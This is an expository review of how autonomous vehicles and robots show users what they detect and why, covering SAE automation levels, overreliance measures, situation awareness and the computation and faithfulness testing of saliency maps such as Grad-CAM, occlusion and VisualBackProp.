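# Saliency cues and real-time alerts for users of autonomous vehicles and robots

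## Users, automation levels and misuse

Autonomous vehicles and robots can use pictures, sounds, messages or vibrations to show people what the machine has detected, what it is doing and why, or how close it is to its limits. Designers add this feedback to help people understand the machine and to keep them from relying on it where it performs badly. The subject draws on human factors research, which has for decades studied how pilots, plant operators and drivers work with automation, and on explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model's outputs understandable. Much of the research measures how far people trust or like a display, which doesn't show whether they understood the machine or relied on it at the right times.

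Suppose a car that is steering and braking by itself on a city street brakes hard, and the person behind the wheel can see no reason why. A heat map over the camera image might highlight the right-hand kerb. This would show the user which part of the image most influenced the braking decision, but they would have to guess what the software had classified that area as. A box around a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van would show what the car has detected, but the display may show thirty boxes on a busy street, and the car need not have braked for this one. The sentence "Braking for pedestrian" gives the action and a reason. A warning tone gets the user's attention at once, but they have to find out the reason for it themselves.

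Suppose the car braked for a shadow when nobody was there. The heat map would highlight the shadow, the box might surround empty pavement, and the sentence might mention a pedestrian the user cannot find. An alert user could catch the mistake from any of these, but would have no way to check the tone against the scene.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) breaks an explanation into four elements, I = (s, a, f, t): the traffic scene s, the action a that the vehicle chose, the factor f that caused the action, and the time t at which the user receives the explanation. In the braking example, the box supplies part of s, the heat map points towards f without naming it, the sentence states both a and f, and the tone conveys little besides t. The stated f may not be the real cause. *Faithfulness* is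 the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually caused the model's output. Software that writes a sentence about the nearest detected object can produce "Braking for pedestrian" when the driving model was reacting to something else.

### Three meanings of "saliency"

Researchers use the word "saliency" for at least three things. A *saliency map* is an image overlay showing how much each region of the input influenced a model's output, like the heat map above. A *perception display* shows what the system has detected, predicted or planned, for example with boxes, coloured objects or a rendered street scene. A *hazard highlight* is a mark designers add to an object to draw a person's gaze, whether or not the object influenced the machine's decision.

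Saliency maps, perception displays and hazard highlights can look alike on a screen, but only the colours in a saliency map give information about why the car braked. If a pedestrian is red in a saliency map, the pixels there weighed heavily in the model's decision. In a perception display, red may simply be the colour for people, and in a hazard highlight it marks something the user should look at.

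Some papers also use "saliency" for coloured outlines around objects. Software can draw these from a list of detections without using the driving decision, so an experiment in which outlines helped people is evidence about perception displays or hazard highlights, not saliency maps. The word also has an older sense in human factors writing. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation lists the "saliency" of status indicators, meaning how noticeable they are, among the things that affect monitoring.

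### The user's job at each automation level

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that the human and the system play in driving. These roles depend on the system's design, regardless of what the person does. For example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The levels exclude systems that only inform drivers or warn them about hazards, so a better screen does not raise a car's level or relieve the driver of any duties.

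At Level 2, partial automation, the car controls steering and speed together while a driver supervises. According to SAE's public chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the driver "must constantly supervise these support features". The driver must also be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association. When the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver has a second or two to decide whether to let it brake or to override it because the car behind is closing in, and feedback has to help with that decision. The driver also receives *attention reminders*, which are alerts triggered by the driver's own behaviour, such as taking their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road.

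At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions while the driver, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", is on standby. According to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the system has to determine whether it is about to leave the conditions it was built for, or has a fault that affects its driving, and then issue a timely request to intervene. This *takeover request* is one kind of *limit warning*, a signal that the system's confidence, sensing or permitted operating conditions are failing. A driver on standby needs enough time to take over and a quick grasp of the scene once the request arrives, but doesn't need an explanation of routine braking.

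At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, and anyone in the car becomes a passenger. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a mother and her fifteen-year-old son in a robotaxi in the rain. A display of the surrounding vehicles and their predicted paths calms the mother, but her anxiety spikes when the taxi brakes suddenly for a pedestrian. Her son, who is learning to drive, wants to hear the reason for each lane change. Neither of them is driving, so the feedback serves reassurance and learning. The scenario assumes that the taxi can handle the conditions safely. If it could not, the same display might still lead the mother to trust it, and even with a more accurate display she could do little except ask to get out.

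According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 edition of the standard allows for some alerts to people inside a Level 4 vehicle and adds terms for remote assistance and remote driving. A *remote assistant* helps a driverless vehicle when it has stopped or needs a decision. After the unexplained braking, the assistant wants to know what is blocking the car and whether the detection is correct, and has to judge both without being in the street.

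SAE's levels cover only road vehicles, so they do not define the role of someone who operates a warehouse or delivery robot. That operator may steer the robot, approve its plans or watch several robots at once. When an operator is watching several, a message that one has stopped for a person may mainly help the operator decide which robot needs attention. Bystanders have no controls, but a pedestrian at a crossing still needs to know whether the car will wait. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a Waymo robotaxi with a roof display that signals to pedestrians in front and drivers behind.

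The formal definitions of Level 2 and Level 3 differ sharply, but a highly capable Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may appear the same to an average driver, according to guidance from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cited by Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the standard, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

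### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

*Misuse* means relying on automation where one should not, deliberately or by mistake. *Disuse* means rejecting or switching off automation that would have performed well. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust and reliance, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

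Lee and See take the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from Parasuraman and Riley, who equated misuse with overreliance and found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. If a hazard is present in one of every thousand checks, an alarm that catches every hazard and misfires on 1% of the safe checks will produce about ten false alarms for every correct one, which gives users a reason to switch it off.

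Whether an act is misuse depends on the user's role. A Level 2 driver who looks away for a minute is misusing the system, but Level 3 systems are designed to allow this, provided the person can still respond to a takeover request. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, but Mukherjee and colleagues review interviews with Tesla drivers, some of whom misjudged the system's limits and some of whom knowingly broke its rules. Better information about the limits could correct the misjudgement but is less likely to change the behaviour of drivers who knowingly break the rules.

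Trust influences people's reliance on automation but does not determine it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and intentions, workload, self-confidence and the time available affect whether trust leads to it. An operator may therefore trust an automatic system and still not use it because engaging it takes too much effort. For this reason, a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

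*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse. *Resolution* is their term for how finely trust follows capability. A driver who trusts her car about the right amount on average, but as much in heavy rain as in sunshine, will still misuse it when it rains. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function. She may rightly trust the car's lane keeping but wrongly extend that trust to its handling of stationary vehicles. A display that makes people more trusting in general helps with neither problem.

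### Situation awareness

A person has *situation awareness* when they perceive the elements around them, understand what those elements mean, and project what happens next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995, and they are unrelated to SAE's levels. In the braking scene, the driver perceives the pedestrian (level 1), understands that she is about to step out and that the car is giving way (level 2), and expects the car to move off once she has crossed (level 3). A box mostly supports perception. A sentence giving the reason supports comprehension, and a drawing of the planned path supports projection.

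The same scheme applies to the machine. Atakishiyev and colleagues ask whether the user knows what the system decided, why, and what it would do in a similar situation later. A driver who understands the road situation well can still misunderstand the car, for instance by failing to notice that the automatic steering has switched off. In their discussion of automated driving, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink list six pitfalls of automation, starting with loss of situation and mode awareness and including misuse and disuse.

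Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that researchers have no universally accepted operational definition of situation awareness, and that one critic considers it merely a label for a variety of cognitive processes. A claim that a display "improved situation awareness" therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers measured it.

### How researchers measure the effects

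Moens and colleagues drew on 14 systematic reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, of which only six had a record of use with drivers. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most extensive evidence of validity, and they recommend it as current best practice despite concerns about its usability. In SAGAT, the experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the scene and asks questions that have right and wrong answers, such as where the nearest car is. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness after the trial. Its weakness is that people do not know what they failed to notice, so in the braking example, a driver who never noticed the pedestrian may rate her awareness highly.

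Gaze tracking runs continuously and doesn't require asking drivers questions, but it mainly measures perception. It can show that a driver looked at a pedestrian, but not what the driver understood. Even a perfect SAGAT score would not rule out misuse, since a driver may know exactly where a lorry is and wrongly rely on the car to deal with it.

Researchers measure takeover performance by timing how long a driver takes to resume control and examining the steering and braking that follow. A late or missing response suggests that the driver relied on the system for too long. The interpretation depends on whether the car issued a takeover request, because a trial with a request tests how people respond to an alert. Drivers supervising Level 2 automation also have to notice failures that come with no alert, and a trial in which the automation fails silently tests that directly.

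The measure most directly related to misuse is the *overreliance rate*, the share of the system's wrong actions or recommendations that the user accepts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions people make with AI advice, all of which used some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions and thirteen reported overreliance. They point out that accuracy alone does not show whether people relied on the advice at the right times. Trust ratings do not show this either, because people can express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them.

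In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers can therefore distinguish people whom the advice misled from people who were already wrong and received advice that agreed with them. A simple overreliance rate counts both groups. Drivers in a moving car seldom give a separate first answer that researchers can record, so the rate alone cannot show whether the automation misled the driver or both missed the same hazard.

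### A worked example of the overreliance rate

Accuracy and misuse can rise together. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Each choice has two options, so a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
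| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 + 12 = 84 | 78 + 8 = 86 |
| Overreliance rate | 8 / 20 = 40% | 12 / 20 = 60% |

With the explanations, the user agreed with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. The user rejected six fewer sound recommendations but also caught four fewer errors. Accuracy rose slightly because most recommendations are right, so researchers who reported only accuracy would record a small success. But if accepting an error is more than one and a half times as harmful as needlessly rejecting a sound recommendation, the explanations did net harm. In a car, an accepted error may cause a collision, while a needless rejection may mean a few seconds of manual driving.

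In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. The plainest display showed only the AI's verdict, and participants decided correctly in 61.8% of trials. The richest display added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for every verdict, and correct decisions rose to 66.9%. However, participants also accepted wrong advice more often, in 16.1% of all trials compared with 14.1% for the plainest display. The overreliance rate, meaning the share of wrong advice that participants accepted, was therefore about 56% with the plainest display and 65% with the richest.

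The evidence for that second increase is weaker. Across all four displays, the differences on trials with wrong advice were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the displays that showed separate verdicts, participants rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice with those displays and 41.9% with the others, a significant difference (p = 0.040). The task was also very different from driving, since participants had at least 20 seconds to study each listing. Still, participants who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%, better than the average under any of the displays, even though their overreliance rate would have been 100%.

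*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes an exploratory comparison in which the explanation format that made the AI's mistakes most obvious reduced the average overreliance rate to 0%, though the researchers cautioned that the result might not hold with more participants.

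## How a saliency map is computed from a driving model

Software draws a saliency map by tracing a model's output back to regions of the camera image. This is easiest to follow in an *end-to-end* driving model, a single neural network that takes in images and produces a driving command. The chip maker NVIDIA built an early one, PilotNet. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that learned to steer from road images paired with human drivers' steering. Its five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording where and how strongly the filter responded. Three fully connected layers then combine these numbers into one output, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight course and grows as the turn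 tightens.

### From camera frame to overlay

The car already runs a forward pass to turn each frame into a command, and the software first saves the feature maps from that pass. The developer then chooses which output to explain, because most methods explain a single number. If a car brakes and swerves slightly at the same moment, the steering output may depend mainly on the kerb while the braking output depends on a pedestrian. A user who wants to know why the car braked but sees the steering map may conclude that it braked for the kerb.

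The outputs that a saliency map can explain depend on the system. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), later versions of PilotNet output a planned path. A developer would have to pick one number from that path, such as the sideways position of a point two seconds ahead. An object detector outputs a class and a box for each object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) drew separate maps for the class and for the position of a box edge.

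The next step, attribution, scores each region of the image for its influence on the chosen output. The grid of scores is often much coarser than the image. The steering network in Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) took an input image of 80 × 160 pixels and had a final grid of 10 × 20 cells, so each cell covered 8 × 8 pixels. Kim and Canny enlarged the grid eightfold and smoothed it. The soft outline of a high-scoring region on such an overlay comes from the smoothing and gives no information about the model. If a distant pedestrian and the van beside her fall in the same cell, the map cannot show which of them influenced the output.

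Before colouring the map, the software usually rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the strongest region scores 2 in one frame and 0.02 in the next, both regions appear in the same deep red. Padmanabhan and colleagues print the original minimum and maximum beside each map. An engineer can use these values, but a driver glancing at a screen is unlikely to read them.

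The overlay also has to be computed quickly. A camera that records 20 frames per second, as in one of Kim and Canny's datasets, delivers a new frame every 50 milliseconds, and the driving model uses part of that time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in a second, so an overlay that arrives a second late shows the view from 14 metres back.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used attribution methods. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful content and position in the image, since the fully connected layers lose the positions. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, which is how fast the chosen output y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. The mean gradient over a feature map is that map's weight:

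αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Computing a saliency map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The output y can be any number that has a gradient, so the formulas work for a steering output as well as for a "dog" or "cat" class score.

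For example, suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map A has a weight of 0.5 and contains a 4 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. Map B has a weight of −0.4 and contains a 3 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere.

| | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Map A × 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Map B × −0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Sum | 2 | −1.2 |
| After ReLU | 2 | 0 |

The overlay colours only the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU with image classification. If y is the score for "cat", negative regions probably belong to something else, such as a dog, and deleting them makes the map cleaner. But if y is a steering output, with positive values for left and negative values for right, the −1.2 is evidence for turning right, and the overlay hides it. When the car goes straight, a strong push to the left from one lane marking may cancel a strong push to the right from the other,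 and the user sees only the push to the left. If the car turns right, an unmodified Grad-CAM map highlights the regions that pushed against the turn.

Developers can avoid this by computing a second map with the sign of the gradient reversed, a variant that Selvaraju and colleagues also describe. In the example, the second map has 1.2 in the bottom right and zero in the top left, and developers could draw the two maps in different colours. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses different colours for positive and negative scores from other methods. Taking absolute values would keep both regions visible but lose the direction. The ReLU causes less trouble for braking, since the user mostly wants to know what made the car brake.

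Another weakness of Grad-CAM is that averaging the gradients can make it colour cells where a small change would not affect the steering. For example, map A's weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 2 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three. If map A had also responded in the top right, Grad-CAM would colour that cell too, despite its gradient of 0.

### Covering parts of the image

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the image, while *occlusion* measures the effect of removing part of it. The software covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If the braking output falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the patch covers the pedestrian, her region scores 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9 when the patch covers the kerb, the kerb scores 0. The two methods can disagree about the same frame because, when the braking output is already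 close to its maximum, a slight change to the pedestrian barely affects it. Her gradient is then small, even though the car would not have braked without her.

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference and measured how well other maps agreed with them on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion, where 1 means that two maps order the regions identically and 0 means no relation. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, scored lower, at 0.168. Even 0.254 is weak agreement, so a driver could see quite different overlays for the same decision depending on which method the manufacturer chose.

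Covering one patch at a time misses causes that work together or stand in for each other. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random combinations of regions instead. If f is the model's output, I the image and M a random mask with values from 0 (covered) to 1 (visible), they estimate the importance of pixel λ from N masks as

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] · N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average visibility. In words, a pixel is important if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The method needs no access to gradients or feature maps, so an outside investigator can use it on a model whose internals the manufacturer keeps secret.

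The drawback of occlusion is that it needs a separate forward pass for each covered cell, or 200 passes for a 10 × 20 grid. At 5 milliseconds per pass, one map would take a second, or 20 camera frames, unless the hardware can process many covered copies at once. Occlusion is therefore better suited to examining a recording after a drive than to a live display.

### Attention maps and causal filtering

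Some networks calculate weights over the image as part of the driving decision. In Kim and Canny's network, each of the 200 grid cells receives an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies the features in each cell by its weight before it calculates the steering. A developer can display these weights with almost no extra computation. Attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the mean error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention.

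A high attention weight means that a cell's features reached the later layers, but those layers may not have used them. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to pass these areas on so that the later layers can determine whether a sign is there. A raw attention map would therefore highlight a bush even if it had no effect on the steering.

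To remove these areas, Kim and Canny added a causal filter. Their software draws 500 random points, more of them where attention is high, and groups nearby points into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time in the original image, runs the network again and keeps only the blobs whose removal affects the steering prediction. The filter removed 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in a set of highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. More than half of the highlighted areas would therefore have misled a user about why the car steered as it did. Most of the footage showed highway driving by day in clear weather, so the share on a busy city street could be quite different.

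The filter can also delete real causes from the map. If either the left or the right lane marking is enough to keep the car on course, blacking out one changes little because the other remains. The filter then deletes both, although the car would go off course if both were missing. Random masks partly avoid this problem because some of them cover both markings.

Attention has not always produced readable maps. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding a plain attention layer to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, produced vague maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

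### VisualBackProp and the pixel-shift test

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a saliency map they could watch in a moving test car to debug PilotNet. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes their method, which uses no gradients. The software averages all the feature maps in each convolutional layer. It enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the layer before it, multiplies it cell by cell with that layer's average, and repeats this until the map is the size of the input image. A pixel is bright only if the filters responded to its surroundings in every layer.

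Computing one map took an average of 2.0 milliseconds on a GeForce GTX 970M graphics chip, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output back through the network neuron by neuron. The 2016 paper describes the two sets of maps as very similar, based on visual comparison alone.

VisualBackProp saves time partly because nobody has to choose an output. It uses only the convolutional layers and ignores the fully connected ones, so *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) questions whether the map truly shows the regions that contributed to the output. This matters for PilotNet, whose designers intended the fully connected layers to act as the steering controller. Replacing those layers with ones that steered the opposite way would not change the map.

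The maps looked convincing. They highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass at the roadside. In one drive, the map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the engineers knew, was not in the training data.

In their 2017 paper, Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels controlled the steering. They selected all pixels above a brightness threshold, extended these regions by 30 pixels in every direction, and moved only these regions sideways. Then they moved only the background, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, moving the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the background changed it far less.

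This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contained most of what PilotNet used, but weaker evidence that it used any particular region. A map that marked every object PilotNet used and several it did not would also pass the test, and the added 30 pixels make passing easier. The test also did not compare the map with one made by another method. A simple edge detector, which uses no information from PilotNet, would also find lane markings, kerbs and cars on most roads.

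### Testing whether a map is faithful

Adebayo and colleagues made that comparison with edge detectors central to their work on image classifiers. They found that some popular methods produced maps very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. This led them to test the methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drawing the map again each time. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change a great deal.

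Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together to get sharper detail, failed for the same reason. Other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible after several rounds of randomising, so someone judging only by appearance would have accepted the maps, even though their positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

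In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that reflects the relation between images and correct labels should look different for this network. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. In its experiments, each image contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, so trained and untrained networks had clearly different things to highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its earlier failure may therefore be partly due to images with one obvious object in the middle, where even a poor map highlights the right place. Street scenes are closer to the modified test in that they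 contain many objects.

The result of the weight test can depend on the model as well as the method. Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the test with three object detectors and four gradient-based methods. One detector, EfficientDet-D0, did well with all four. With another, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a similar checkerboard pattern whether or not the weights were random. The researchers concluded that the result depended more on the detector than on the method. However, they examined only 15 images, scored them partly by eye, and described Faster R-CNN as failing in their captions but passing in their discussion. Even so, a carmaker should test the method on its own model rather than rely on another team's result.

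A saliency map that passes the weight test depends on what the model learned, but it may still mark the wrong regions. *Deletion* and *insertion* curves test this more directly. For deletion, the software removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks most important, and records the model's output. A good map makes the output drop quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. Suppose a braking output starts at 0.9 and, after each quarter of the image is removed, measures 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is 0.25. With a worse map, the output measures 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.55. For insertion, the software adds the most important pixels first to an empty or blurred image, and a large area is better.

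Petsiuk and colleagues proposed these curves as an alternative to comparing maps with outlines drawn by people, which penalises a correct map if the model relies on unexpected parts of the image. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and would score badly against an outline of the car. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends the curves to detectors by measuring how closely the model's new detections match the original one.

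The results depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region pasted onto a plain background may lead a classifier to label it a balloon. On a road, a grey block could resemble an obstacle and make a car brake harder. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that insertion starts from an image very unlike the original scene and favors spread-out maps, while deletion favors sharp ones. The same map can therefore rank high on one curve and low on the other. The pixel-shift test avoids blank patches but leaves gaps or overlaps where regions have moved.

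A good score on such measures does not guarantee a useful map either. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 166 participants. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores overall, even though it fails Adebayo's weight test, but Grad-CAM helped participants most in judging an image classifier.

The choice of output is even harder with newer vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and can produce both words and driving commands. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the words of image captions, so a developer could in principle draw one map for the word "pedestrian" and another for the braking command. If the two maps differ, the words may not give the reason for the braking. Many recent models are also transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and rely heavily on attention.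 *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that one transformer's maps changed markedly under the weight test, as they should. That model classified photographs, so the result is little evidence about models that drive. VisualBackProp's time of 2.0 milliseconds is also little guide to how long a map would take to compute for a large transformer.

### Causal confusion

A perfectly faithful map may still show a model that drives for the wrong reasons. PilotNet and similar models learn by imitation, predicting what a human driver did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well in the recordings that a model can achieve a low error by braking when the light is on, without learning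 anything about pedestrians. When the model drives by itself, nobody presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car does not stop.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard in this example as a hidden common cause of the human's braking and the light switching on. The two therefore occur together in the recordings, even though the light never caused a human to brake.

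Past behaviour can mislead a model in the same way, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's recent path. It was better at predicting the recorded human driving, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The number of collisions varied widely between runs, but the shorter distance and higher number of human interventions also indicate worse driving.

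A saliency map may or may not reveal the problem. A bright spot on the dashboard light would alert an engineer at once. But a car's speed and recent path often enter the model as separate numbers, which an overlay on the camera image cannot show. Because the colours are rescaled, the car ahead could appear deep red as the most influential part of the image, even if the image as a whole contributed almost nothing to the braking. Coarse maps can also hide which cue the model uses. A model that brakes for the lit brake lights of the car ahead and one that brakes because the gap is shrinking might both highlight the back of that car, but the first would fail to brake for a stationary lorry with its lights off.

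Faithfulness tests do not catch causal confusion, because they examine what caused the model's output. Blacking out the dashboard light changes that output, so Kim and Canny's filter would keep the light and a deletion curve would fall steeply. To find out whether the model has learned the right cause, engineers have to know what made the human brake. De Haan and colleagues propose finding this out by intervention. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then use an expert's answers, or the rewards from letting the model drive, to identify the subset that leads to good driving. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or more than a billion for thirty inputs, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticizes the method because its complexity grows exponentially.

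## What users learn from saliency maps

A faithful saliency map helps only if users draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers often test this by asking people to predict what a model will do with a new image. Someone who understands why a car braked for one pedestrian should be able to say whether it would brake for the next. These predictions measure how well people understand the model, but not how much they rely on it. Most of these experiments use photographs of animals and everyday objects, and participants have minutes to study them, whereas the driver of a Level 2 vehicle has a second or two.

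### Predicting what a classifier will recognise

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs and the network's result for each. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and reported one that was not there in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

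Participants with maps predicted the network's answer correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct prediction over 14 photographs. Confidence did not differ between the groups. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants did not know this proportion, but the comparison shows how hard the network remained for them to predict.

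Across all groups, participants foresaw 79.4% of the network's correct recognitions but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Even with saliency maps, they foresaw fewer than half of the errors of either kind. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Expecting too much of a system in difficult cases can lead to misuse, although the experiment did not measure reliance. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not allow firm comparisons between types of error, partly because they included no photographs in which the network had correctly reported nothing.

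The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, those a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, made up 83.9% of the features named by the group with maps and 54.6% of those named by the group without. But the maps improved participants' predictions only slightly, perhaps because contrast and lighting also affect the network. These are properties of the whole image, so a map cannot highlight them and may even draw attention away from them.

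Maps were also nearly useless when the network missed an object, because they highlighted very little. A map does not mark missing evidence, such as a cat's face obscured by shadow, even though a person can see the shadow in the image. On the road, a missed pedestrian is often the most dangerous error, and an overlay could be almost blank where she is standing.

### Comparing three kinds of map

Kares and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency methods and found that the best mathematical scores did not coincide with the best human judgements. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw guided backpropagation maps, and a third saw maps from LIME, which hides segments of an image and displays the ones that most affect the output. Most participants were computing or communications graduates, and all had to pass a comprehension test.

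In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs from one class, such as a breed of dog, each with its saliency map. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would get right, then predicted whether it would be right or wrong on six more photographs.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accuracy estimate (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
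| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups. On single photographs, it did significantly better than the LIME group only. All the differences were small. However, guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion.

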